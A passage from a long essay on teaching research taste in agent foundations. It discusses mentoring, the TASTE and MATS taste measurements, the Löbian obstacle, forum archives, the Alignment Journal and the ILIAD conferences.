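Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) starts from the same shortage of feedback. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. Olah, who also works on understanding neural networks, suggests writing down a list of ideas, having a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing any ratings the researcher still disagrees with after some thought. Students can also watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea they once had, which gives them feedback without having to test it themselves.

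Feedback of this kind is quick but unreliable. Suppose half of a student's ideas are good, and a mentor can tell which ones 70 percent of the time. Each rating then carries 1 − H(0.7) ≈ 0.12 bits of information, where H measures the uncertainty that remains, while a project that conclusively tests one idea carries 1 bit. Ten ratings in an afternoon would therefore teach the student slightly more than one such project that took half a year. This holds only if the mentor's mistakes are random, because a mentor with a fixed blind spot will repeat the same mistake in every rating.

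Neither Nanda nor Olah offers a way to check that a student's taste has improved. In 2026 a group at Anthropic and the staff of MATS each tried to measure taste, for other purposes.

### The TASTE benchmark

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research in *TASTE*. They first had to find out whether human researchers agree about such proposals, and that part of the work is more relevant to mentoring.

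The team began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each proposal, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defenses against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail in use. The team kept 45 questions, including some it had written itself. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals in response, and the team kept three for each question.

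Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged these 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs and discussed their disagreements before everyone revised their scores. They were allotted about six minutes per proposal to judge alone and four to discuss.

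Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's conversation. Two partners who had only persuaded each other would therefore not raise the agreement figure.

Before discussion, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, when coin tosses would have given 50. Among strongly confident judgments after discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time. That comparison changes two things at once, and the full results look less tidy:

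| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among people who said they were sure, from 59 to 68 percent. That rise could be luck, since it is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after.

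The final benchmark uses a stricter filter, keeping a pair only if the researcher who supplies the "right" answer felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Among these wide-gap, high-confidence pairs, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 79 percent after it, which is better evidence that talking helped. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, they had 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

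It isn't surprising that such a filter raises the figure. Suppose each researcher's score is the proposal's real quality plus a random personal error with standard deviation σ. If two proposals differ in quality by d, a researcher will put the better one first with probability

Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50 percent when d is zero, about 76 percent when d equals σ, and about 92 percent when d is twice σ. Dropping the close pairs therefore raises agreement without making anyone a better judge. The 77 percent applies to clear cases in which somebody felt sure, whereas a researcher choosing a next project is usually hesitating between ideas that look about equally good.

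But if the researchers had no taste in common, filtering for confident judgments with wide score gaps would still have left them agreeing only half the time. Agreement did stay between 45 and 56 percent for judgments made with weak or medium confidence, even when the scores were two points apart. So the researchers seem to have shared some taste, and to have known roughly when they were using it.

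The exact figure is uncertain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without those four, agreement falls to about 70 percent. For many pairs, no outsider had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where the same outsider had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

### What the researchers gained from talking

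The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9 percent, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 percent both researchers found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up these disagreements, and so could a better text.

Other disagreements were closer to taste. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal because it was the simplest first step, while a partner thought it unoriginal. They still disagreed after they understood each other's views.

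Discussion did more than average out errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores, agreement with outsiders was 57 percent, no better than before discussion. The partners must have learned something from each other's reasons that they couldn't have learned from the scores alone, and part of that may have been humility. Across different questions, the number of comparisons with strong confidence and a wide gap halved after discussion, from 270 to 135, so people may have been withdrawing firm opinions that rested on a mistake. Knowing when to distrust a first impression is a useful part of taste, and a mentor can plausibly teach it.

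The researchers didn't score a new set of proposals alone afterward, so we don't know whether they came away with better judgment or only reached better verdicts on the proposals in the study. A mentoring program would need to know whether its fellows' judgment improves, and could test this by having them judge unseen proposals at the start and end of their stay.

Of the 19 AI models tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 scored clearly above chance, and only narrowly, at 60 percent. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, that two other newer models scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little. The humans were also close to chance before they discussed the proposals with a partner, and the models had no partner. It is fair to conclude only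 that models do worse than researchers who have just discussed the proposals with a colleague.

Baig and colleagues gave the models dozens of the researchers' past scores and comments. This helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a reviewer liked. One explanation was that a certain reviewer marks down work built on synthetic data and rarely gives a 4. A student trying to learn taste from a mentor's written verdicts could easily make the same mistake, learning what the mentor tends to like without learning why.

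### The MATS test for applicants

MATS wanted to spot taste in people it had not yet trained. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 program. Many of the mentors in empirical research asked applicants to take a test that involved assessing an imaginary research direction. Each mentor or team then ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares test results with these rankings for 393 test-takers, about a quarter of whom were ranked.

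MATS summarizes the taste test's accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. The test's AUC was 0.634, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.570 to 0.694.

The general score that MATS gives empirical applicants, which combines research skills, technical ability and soft skills, did about as well as the taste test, with an AUC of 0.624. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.030), so the taste test isn't just measuring general ability. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best combination of them would have an AUC of about 0.68. That would be better than either score alone, but mentors would still have to do most of the choosing themselves.

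Graders also sorted the answers into tiers. Mentors ranked 47 percent of top-tier applicants and 12 percent of bottom-tier applicants. A separate group of 24 applicants had misused AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4, but mentors ranked only three of them. Applicants can evidently score well for taste on an unsupervised written test by using AI to answer it.

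The comparison is also partly circular. MATS says that mentors looked past the high scores of applicants who had cheated, which suggests that mentors could see the scores. A mentor who trusts the test will rank people who did well on it, and the test will then seem to predict the ranking. A place on a mentor's list is also only a forecast that somebody will do good research. A better check would compare the scores with the research these people have produced after a few years.

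MATS had earlier relied on fellows to rate themselves. After its winter 2023–24 program, the average fellow reported a gain in research taste of 1.35 points out of ten, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge and 1.53 for depth of technical skill. The smaller gain for taste is plausible, because a few months is long enough to read widely but not to learn whether a project was a good choice. But people need taste to judge their own taste, so a fellow who had learned to see how weak their early ideas were might have given themselves a lower score at the end.

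### When the mentor is wrong

All these figures except the fellows' self-ratings measure agreement with other researchers, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. Some people who replied to Olah online went further. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones, and conceded that this applied to his own advice too. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear mainly from people who ignored advice and succeeded.

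In experimental work, results can sometimes show that a mentor was wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses results to measure a narrower kind of taste. A human or AI researcher is given a problem in AI development, rather than choosing one, and designs one experiment after another while a separate AI agent writes the code. A researcher who matches an expert's result with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste, and reviewers' opinions don't affect the score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts by a factor of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

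People who want to judge a proposal before it is carried out usually rely on expert opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,099 machine learning proposals into sound and unsound, using the scores that conference reviewers gave the finished papers. Twelve researchers also judged 327 of them from the proposals alone. On average, AI models approved 74 percent of the unsound proposals. Prompting the models to be strict cut this to 20 percent, but it also cut their approval of sound proposals from 92 to 36 percent. As a group, the models rejected more proposals of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Students of a severe mentor can also learn to reject more without judging better, and to outsiders this may look like good taste.

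This is a serious objection for agent foundations. Results in the field seldom settle who was right, so a student could adopt a mentor's error and work from it for ten years without finding out. Asking several mentors helps only if they make different mistakes. If three mentors are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. If they all share the same mistaken assumption, asking all three is no better than asking one. Several of the field's most experienced people may share such assumptions because they worked in the same office at MIRI.

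The best reply is that a student with no mentor also makes mistakes, and gets even less correction. A good mentor also gives reasons that a student can check. If a mentor gave up on a definition because a certain theorem failed, the student can check whether it still fails, and may find a way around it. A student who has heard only that the mentor dislikes the definition can only accept or reject the mentor's judgment. Olah's exercises also provide some protection, since students list ways their own community has been wrong and make the strongest case for a rival school.

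This seems right to me where a mentor can give reasons, but some of a mentor's taste will be hunches the mentor can't explain, which students have to either take on trust or set aside. That is a good reason to learn from people who disagree with each other, but a poor reason to learn from nobody, at least for beginners, because their own hunches are untested.

### Judging theory

The results of TASTE and the MATS test apply only partly to agent foundations, because both deal with empirical research. The TASTE reviewers were choosing projects for two people with four months and a compute budget. The MATS test-takers had applied to empirical mentors, while theory mentors draw up their own lists.

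The finding about conversation probably carries over to theory. Theorists misread each other and miss earlier work at least as easily as experimenters do, and a few minutes with the right person can fix it, as when Demski explained that tiling was about trust rather than copying. The finding that researchers share some taste may not carry over. If experimenters disagree about whether a technique will work in new settings, somebody can eventually test it, but theorists who disagree about whether a definition captures what real agents do may have no test to run. Theorists might agree less often as a result, or they might agree more often because they trained together, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

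A version of TASTE for agent foundations would also be hard to staff. The field has perhaps a few dozen people, so ten experienced judges would be a large part of it, and many of them already know each other's opinions.

Meanwhile, AI is quickly getting better at the other skills of a theorist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI seems to be improving more slowly at choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading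 political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In safety research, frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects AI to take over tasks where a number can measure progress, leaving people to decide which numbers are worth improving.

All this fits the AFFINE organizers' expectation that finding the right questions will become the bottleneck. That bottleneck may not last, since by Sherburn's main measure the best models' taste in experiments has been doubling about every three months since December 2025. But the field would still need a way to check a model's taste in theoretical work before relying on it.

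Former MIRI researchers could build a test of research taste for both students and models. After MIRI's years of secrecy, they presumably remember approaches they tried, dropped and never published. With MIRI's permission, a mentor could describe one of these as it first looked and ask what would go wrong. If the team dropped the approach because a proof failed, the mentor could check the answer against that failure, but if the team just lost interest, the question would only test whether the student or model thinks like the team.

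## The forum canon and what it leaves out

Agent foundations researchers have put most of their published work online for free. A newcomer in a town with no other researchers can read the same texts as someone in Berkeley, without taking up an expert's time. If the written record were good enough, MIRI's exit would matter much less.

### Embedded Agency

The central text is the survey of puzzles that Demski and Garrabrant wrote at MIRI. Demski is best known for it, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*.

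*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) groups the problems facing an agent that is part of its own world under four headings. "Decision theory" is about how an agent can compare its options when it can't treat the world as a function that takes an action and returns an outcome. "Embedded world-models" is about describing a world with a model small enough to fit inside it. "Robust delegation" covers successors and helpers that are more capable than the agent that builds them. "Subsystem alignment" is about the agent's own parts, whose goals can conflict. For example, an agent might build a smaller planner to look for good plans, and that planner might pursue a slightly different goal.

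The survey is informal and sets out problems rather than solutions. It frames questions that people had studied separately as all arising because the agent is part of the world. A reader can get this framing from the text alone. One commenter on *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the series, wrote that they now had some understanding of what MIRI's agent foundations work was about.

But even this text needed a substantial update. MIRI first released it in 2018, as blog posts and a shorter hand-drawn version, and updated it in August 2020, according to its *Embedded Agency* page. In Bensinger and Demski's *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*, Demski explained that the old version often gestured at an idea without going far enough to explain it. This fits Collins's finding that experts often don't notice what a learner is missing.

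The authors also left some things out on purpose. A reader of the opening post asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency covers, and what the other large pieces are. For reasons of epistemic hygiene, the reply gave only the part of the picture that was "descriptive, and not prescriptive." This was considerate, since a prominent researcher's ranking could stop readers from forming their own. But a reader deciding which problem deserves a year of work won't find the authors' answer there.

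The survey draws on a few technical papers, which MIRI lists in the order a reader will need them. Two of the main ones are "Logical Induction" and "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle." The second came out in 2013, and people kept discussing it in posts and comments long afterward.

### The Alignment Forum as an archive

Most of the remaining record is on the Alignment Forum. Its predecessor, the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, started around 2015. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates a trial version of the new site to July 2018 and the official launch to October 29 of that year. According to a note in Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018), everything from the old site is available on the new one.

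The founders wrote on the EA Forum that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to allow much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

A forum preserves things that a journal would drop. A journal article usually presents a result in its final form. Under a forum post, you can also read what confused people, how the author answered and which objections the author accepted. The exchange in which Demski explained that tiling was about trust rather than copying would never have appeared in a journal. Commenters on LessWrong can mark a comment as one they no longer endorse while leaving it readable, so some mistakes stay on the record. Researchers also post why a problem interests them years before they have a theorem about it, and these explanations come closer than any other writing to recording research taste.

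The reviewing has been less impressive. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, argue that feedback on forums is very uneven. They say a few posts attract deep scrutiny, but experts seldom look closely at anything except the most popular work. Nobody has to review a post, and an expert who does gets little credit from universities.

It is also hard to tell which work is still current. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier index of the field, describes the field as having "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers have no common knowledge of what others are doing, what they have abandoned and why, or which new ideas are old ones under another name. Someone who finds a promising post from 2014 may have no way to know whether its author gave up on the idea in 2015.

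Citations don't help much. Forum authors link to earlier posts when they remember to, and the software collects these links. It shows 29 links to one well-known post from later posts and comments, counting cross-posts. Some of these posts and comments build on the original and others mention it in passing, and a reader has to open them all to find out which.

### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle is the older, proof-based form of the tiling problem. It is a good test of what a reader can learn from the record because people have written about it at every level, from textbook proofs to comment threads.

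Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. It seems harmless for T to endorse its own proofs by proving □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true." Löb's theorem says that this is almost never possible:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." In symbols, ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

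1. If T proved ψ, it could prove □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ amounts to. It could also prove □ψ, by checking its own proof. From these two it could prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Chaining this onto step 1, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. T can check that proof, so T proves □ψ.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

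If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an agent, A, performs an action b only after proving in T that b → G, where G means that A's goal is achieved. A is considering whether to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule in the same system.

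1. A reads B's program and proves that if B performs b, then T proves b → G. In symbols, B's performing b implies □(b → G).
2. To approve B, A has to prove that if B performs b, then G.
3. A therefore needs a step from □(b → G) to b → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step for an action only if it can prove outright that the action achieves the goal.

So A can approve B only by justifying each of B's possible actions directly. That defeats the purpose of building B, which is to find good actions A hasn't thought of. If T could prove the step for all actions at once, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* entry defines the obstacle as this inability to establish trust by formal proof.

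It doesn't help to require that B never act without a proof and never build a successor that lacks this restriction, though this is the natural first repair and readers have suggested versions of it in forum threads more than once. A already knows that B will have a proof, but A can't show that every statement with a proof in T is true.

Another repair is to give A a stronger system, T + 1, which consists of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A can then trust a B that uses T. But B can trust only a successor that uses a system weaker than T, and the same limit applies to every later successor. If the first agent uses T + 100, its successors are down to T after a hundred generations. Each reasons less powerfully than its parent, although the hope was that they would improve.

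A careful reader could learn all of this alone, but the text doesn't settle whether the obstacle is fundamental or arises only because the agents studied act on proofs. People who suspect the latter can point out that nobody builds AI systems this way. Today's models learn from examples, and humans trust their colleagues and future selves without proving anything about them.

On the other side, an AI that rewrites itself may do so many times, and small risks add up. If each change has a chance ε of corrupting its goals, the goals survive n changes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a billion changes and a one-in-a-billion risk for each, that is only about 37 percent. It is hard to see what except proof could give confidence much better than one in a billion. A defender of the research said it would count against this view if someone argued convincingly that an emulated human brain could safely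 modify itself a great many times using ordinary human reasoning. Nobody seems to have produced such an argument that both sides accept. Other defenders have conceded that working on the obstacle directly might be a mistake, since whoever can build such an AI may resolve it along the way.

I think the proof-based version is partly an artifact, but the question of when to trust a reasoner as good as yourself would remain without it. Demski seems to agree, having recast tiling as a problem about trust in general. But a student who reads the 2013 paper first could easily spend a year on provability before finding Demski's post.

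Readers get even less help from the text in choosing among repairs. Some researchers have looked for infinite descending chains of systems in which each proves the next trustworthy and the systems never become too weak to continue. Others have replaced proof with probability. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future probabilities in roughly the right way, although trusting a successor's beliefs is different from trusting what it will do with them. A more modest proposal is to leave one part of the AI fixed, so that it never has to approve a change to its own standards of reasoning, but this limits how far it can improve. A newcomer can find arguments for all of these, but no record of which ones the MIRI team tried in private and dropped.

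The original paper also owed a lot to conversation. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, credits the research to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, with substantial refinement at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and more at another in April 2013. Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz worked on it at the November workshop. The paper is about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians, and a reader can't reconstruct from it what the researchers considered and rejected.

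### Texts that teach the practice

A few texts are meant to teach how to do research rather than what researchers have found. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page collects such writing from across AI safety. It includes Christiano's description of his methodology, Mark Xu's personal account of theoretical research, and Chi Nguyen's interview with the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld about conceptual work. But much of the list is about experiments, and none of the first fifteen posts is by Demski, Garrabrant or Eisenstat. The nearest equivalents from MIRI's team are a set of mathematical exercises and a guide to running a research group.

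Garrabrant published the fixed point exercises in November 2018. When people asked him what mathematics to learn for agent foundations, he told them either to take the introductory class in every subfield or to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. He thought these were nearly the same advice, because fixed point theorems appear throughout mathematics. A fixed point of a function f is an input x with f(x) = x. The full sequence, *Fixed Points*, has about thirty exercises and four examples of research that uses fixed points.

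One easy early exercise is to color a row of points blue or green, with blue at one end and green at the other, and show that the color changes an odd number of times along the row. For a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself, we can color a point x blue if f(x) is greater than x and green if it is less. Unless an endpoint is a fixed point, 0 is blue and 1 is green, so somewhere two neighboring points have different colors. As we put the points closer together, these pairs close in on a place where f(x) = x. The same idea with triangles and three colors gives Brouwer's fixed point theorem for two dimensions.

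A reader working alone can learn a great deal from this. They can check their proofs, read other people's solutions behind spoiler tags in the comments, and by the end they will have proved theorems from topology and logic themselves. They can also pick up some taste from Garrabrant's discussion, which explains why a correct proof can still be a little unsatisfying. He distinguishes theorems that show how to reach a fixed point by repeating a step from topological ones like Brouwer's, which show only that a fixed point exists and give no way to choose if there are several. Logical inductors depend on Brouwer's theorem, and Garrabrant warns that constructions of this kind inherit the theorem's "philosophical baggage."

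Participants in a MIRI summer program tested the exercises before publication. LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* page shows 51 comments on the topological set, 25 on the diagonalization set and 12 on the iteration set. The three sets were posted within a week of each other, so the drop suggests that many readers stopped after the first, though some may have gone on without commenting. One person who worked through the topological problems was very glad of them but doubted that they would help with alignment. Comment counts don't show whether anybody who finished went on to do research.

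MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which Demski posted in 2019, is closer to the tacit part of the work. MIRI wrote it for MIRIx groups, local groups of outsiders whose basic expenses MIRI helped cover. The guide advises against studying first and contributing later, because there is always more to study. It tells readers to list what confuses them, choose whatever seems most interesting and keep restating it until it becomes a claim that is definitely true or false. Anyone with no questions should say, "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem," and describe the solution until they get stuck. The guide also recommends that fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, center on existing material.

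The most useful part may be the advice on conversation. At any moment, one person should be trying to convey an idea and another trying to understand it. The listener repeats the idea in different words, turns it into formal statements where possible, and looks for places where it could mean two things, so as to ask which is meant. Even if the idea has a fatal flaw, the listener should first help recover the intuition behind it. Nobody should attack the idea until it is clear. This is a good description of what Demski's correspondents get from him, and two beginners could practice it.

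Much of this is unavailable to someone working alone, who can write lists of questions but has no one to play the listener. The authors also write that progress is much easier "when your own taste drives you forward." A beginner's taste may be poor, and the guide offers few ways to find out. An experienced researcher who reviewed the guide mildly disagreed on this point, arguing that there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment. The reviewer still thought the advice was right for its likely audience, people who feel they must understand everything before they can play with a question.

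The evidence that people used the guide is favorable but limited. When MIRI announced it, three MIRIx groups were listed as becoming more active: a new one in Irvine, one restarting in Seattle and one seeking members in Vancouver. By 2022 MIRI had largely stopped updating its older research guide and was sending newcomers to the Field Guide instead, as a copy on Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* page shows. The AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page still lists the Field Guide in 2026.

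The most detailed testimony comes from the organizer of a Paris meetup, in the comments on the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. In January 2019 he was explaining a paper on reinforcement learning to three very able guests when he realized that they didn't know enough to ask interesting questions. He gave up on the paper and asked what they would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth and couldn't recruit anyone. One guest took a marker and began to work out probabilities on the board, and the discussion that followed was the organizer's most interesting of the year. He recommended that other organizers reread the guide before and after every meeting.

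But he changed the format before reading the guide, so his story supports its advice without showing that he learned anything from the text. He got the question from a MIRI researcher, who had asked it a year earlier when interviewing him for the summer program.

### Explainers and a journal

One way to improve the written record is to write more explainers, which restate someone else's result so that more people can understand it. Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, posted a less technical walkthrough of the tiling paper within months of its release, along with a list of typos and suggestions. Fellows at Dovetail write explainers as part of their training, and Iliad publishes notes for its course. Explainers take little effort to write, and AI models can now help a great deal with drafting and checking them.

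Explainers are well suited to results, as the rescue of Freedman's proof shows, but less suited to an unsettled field. Altair found it so hard to put Dovetail's ideas in a clear order that he wrote a densely linked wiki instead. In *About this wiki*, he attributes the difficulty to the field being both interdisciplinary and "pre-paradigmatic," meaning that researchers don't yet agree on basic assumptions. He adds that most of them would accept very few statements about the field without changes. Alignment research more widely is also unsettled. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* notes that research agendas start from very different formulations of the problem. A clear explainer of one agenda may leave readers thinking that the choice of formulation was obvious.

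The other remedy is the Alignment Journal, incubated by Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. The journal partly reverses the bet the Alignment Forum's founders made in 2018. ILIAD's organizers observed that conferences followed by journals had helped start or speed up several fields, including game theory.

ILIAD's first attempt at publishing workshop papers, from its 2024 conference, produced nine and took more than eight months. The organizers had assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted papers, so reviewers often judged work outside their expertise. For the 2025 conference, the organizers paid $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract," a short public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organizers had expected authors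 and reviewers to argue over these abstracts, but very few did.

The new journal keeps both ideas. Under one payment scheme its founders floated, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with bonuses for speed and for writing the abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with an abstract, would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

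This is a lot for a review, but the founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so it seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the paper is right.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that anyone could now submit. That day the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones. Two of the four had no reviewers yet. One of the other two is about agent foundations. It extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and capable agent must contain a model of its world, which an outsider could recover by questioning the agent. The new version covers agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them.

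The Alignment Journal's scope looks promising for preserving tacit knowledge. Its editors explicitly welcome agent foundations, and one of the eight senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy, is a former MIRI research associate. They will accept synthesis without new results if it is insightful enough. They also want more negative results, including attempts at formalization "that failed for an articulable reason." If former MIRI researchers wrote up their abandoned approaches to the Löbian obstacle in this form, newcomers would have the record they most obviously lack. Unlike a forum post, the journal would also give the researchers a citable publication.

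But a submission has to make a claim precise enough to be wrong, and the editors expect to reject essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. When the founders first described the project in *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked whether they would take very speculative philosophy that even its author still found unclear. One organizer answered that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal, but conceded that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered. The reader admitted that the posts he had in mind probably couldn't go in a journal.

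That decision seems right for a journal that still has to earn a reputation. But early hunches about what to work on will stay on the forum, and a researcher who dropped an idea because it "felt wrong" will have no better place to report it. The journal is also still small, with one year of core funding from a pooled donor fund and some additional support, so the field would be unwise to depend on it yet.

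### Can reading be enough?

The best argument for text is that agent foundations deals in definitions, theorems and arguments, which can all be written down, rather than equipment such as electrodes that must be filed into shape. Its forums also preserve far more of the surrounding conversation than physics journals did in 1949. A patient reader can follow a dispute about the Löbian obstacle through several rounds and see which objections the experts took seriously, which is a fair substitute for overhearing them in an office.

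The field's founders also had nobody to teach them agent foundations, so they relied on textbooks on logic and decision theory and on each other. People without a MIRI to learn from developed whatever taste MIRI's team had in 2024, so a new group could presumably do the same.

Some people have made substantial progress by reading. Soares was a software engineer working through MIRI's recommended textbooks when he wrote his walkthrough in December 2013. Thirteen months later he introduced MIRI's follow-up paper on how an agent can trust its successors. In 2018 a commenter on Garrabrant's exercises asked how long a programmer who knew basic algebra and had two hours a day would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. Another reader replied that they had been in that position at the start of that year and could now make their way through "Logical Induction."

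AI strengthens the argument. In 2013, a reader stuck on a step in a proof had to find a logician or wait for a reply. A current model can explain the step immediately, suggest an easier example and check the reader's attempt.

I find this persuasive for results and most framings, but less so for taste. Soares had learned enough to explain a hard paper, but MIRI then hired him, and he did his research among colleagues. The 2018 reader had learned to follow a proof, which is a different skill from choosing what to prove. Nobody knows how many others read the same texts and gave up, or worked for years on something the experts had quietly abandoned for reasons they never wrote down. An AI model can't supply those reasons either. The founders did learn without teachers, but they talked to each other constantly, and it took them about a decade.

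## The ILIAD conferences

Agent foundations researchers can no longer talk at MIRI's office. The largest regular gathering where they can meet is ILIAD, Iliad's yearly conference on mathematical approaches to alignment.

### Three summers at Lighthaven

All three conferences so far took place at Lighthaven, a conference center in Berkeley. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications on June 5, 2024, a few weeks before MIRI's team left. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) followed.

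| Conference | Dates | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | August 28 to September 3, 2024 | about 120 |
| ODYSSEY | August 25 to 29, 2025 | more than 100 |
| AENEID | August 3 to 7, 2026 | 150 to 200 expected |

The organizers advertised each conference as a five-day event, made tickets free and offered some people help with travel and lodging. Because ILIAD is an unconference, a student with a half-formed idea can run a session on it for the people best able to criticize it, if they choose to come. The student also has to decide which of several sessions to attend, which takes some of the judgment that newcomers are there to learn.

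Agent foundations is a minority interest at these meetings. The 2024 program had five tracks: agent foundations, singular learning theory, computational mechanics, causal incentives, and a track led by Wentworth on how everything fits together. Of the eleven speakers listed in *Announcing ILIAD*, three (Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth) work mainly on agent foundations. The organizers named six subjects for 2025 and 2026, replacing Wentworth's track with debate and scalable oversight, two ways of supervising AI systems.

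Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, which holds a copy of the conference's site, lists fourteen confirmed attendees for 2025. Only Wentworth and Andrew Critch, a coauthor of "Logical Induction," have a clear connection to agent foundations. But such lists are partly publicity, and this one omits Demski and Eisenstat, who both wrote papers for the event. Agent foundations probably made up about a fifth of what the organizers advertised, but its share of the actual sessions depended on who proposed them.

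The other subjects are mathematical too, but somebody can master one and know almost nothing about the next. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies which solutions a learning system settles on. Roughly speaking, after n examples the system favors the region of possible settings with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the region's average error and λ measures its complexity. A simple region that makes slightly more errors wins at first, and a more complex and accurate one overtakes it as n grows. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered, groups together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future, and asks how a system stores and processes that information. Researchers use both theories to study trained neural networks. Neither will help anyone get around the Löbian obstacle, though both bear on how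 an agent could fit a useful model of the world into a small space.

Iliad also runs a smaller conference, open to applicants, that covers only agent foundations. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) describes plans for the third in the series, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from March 2 to 6, 2026. It was planned for about 35 people, which could be most of the field, and its topics included decision theory, logical induction, causality and abstraction.

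### A plan older than the exit

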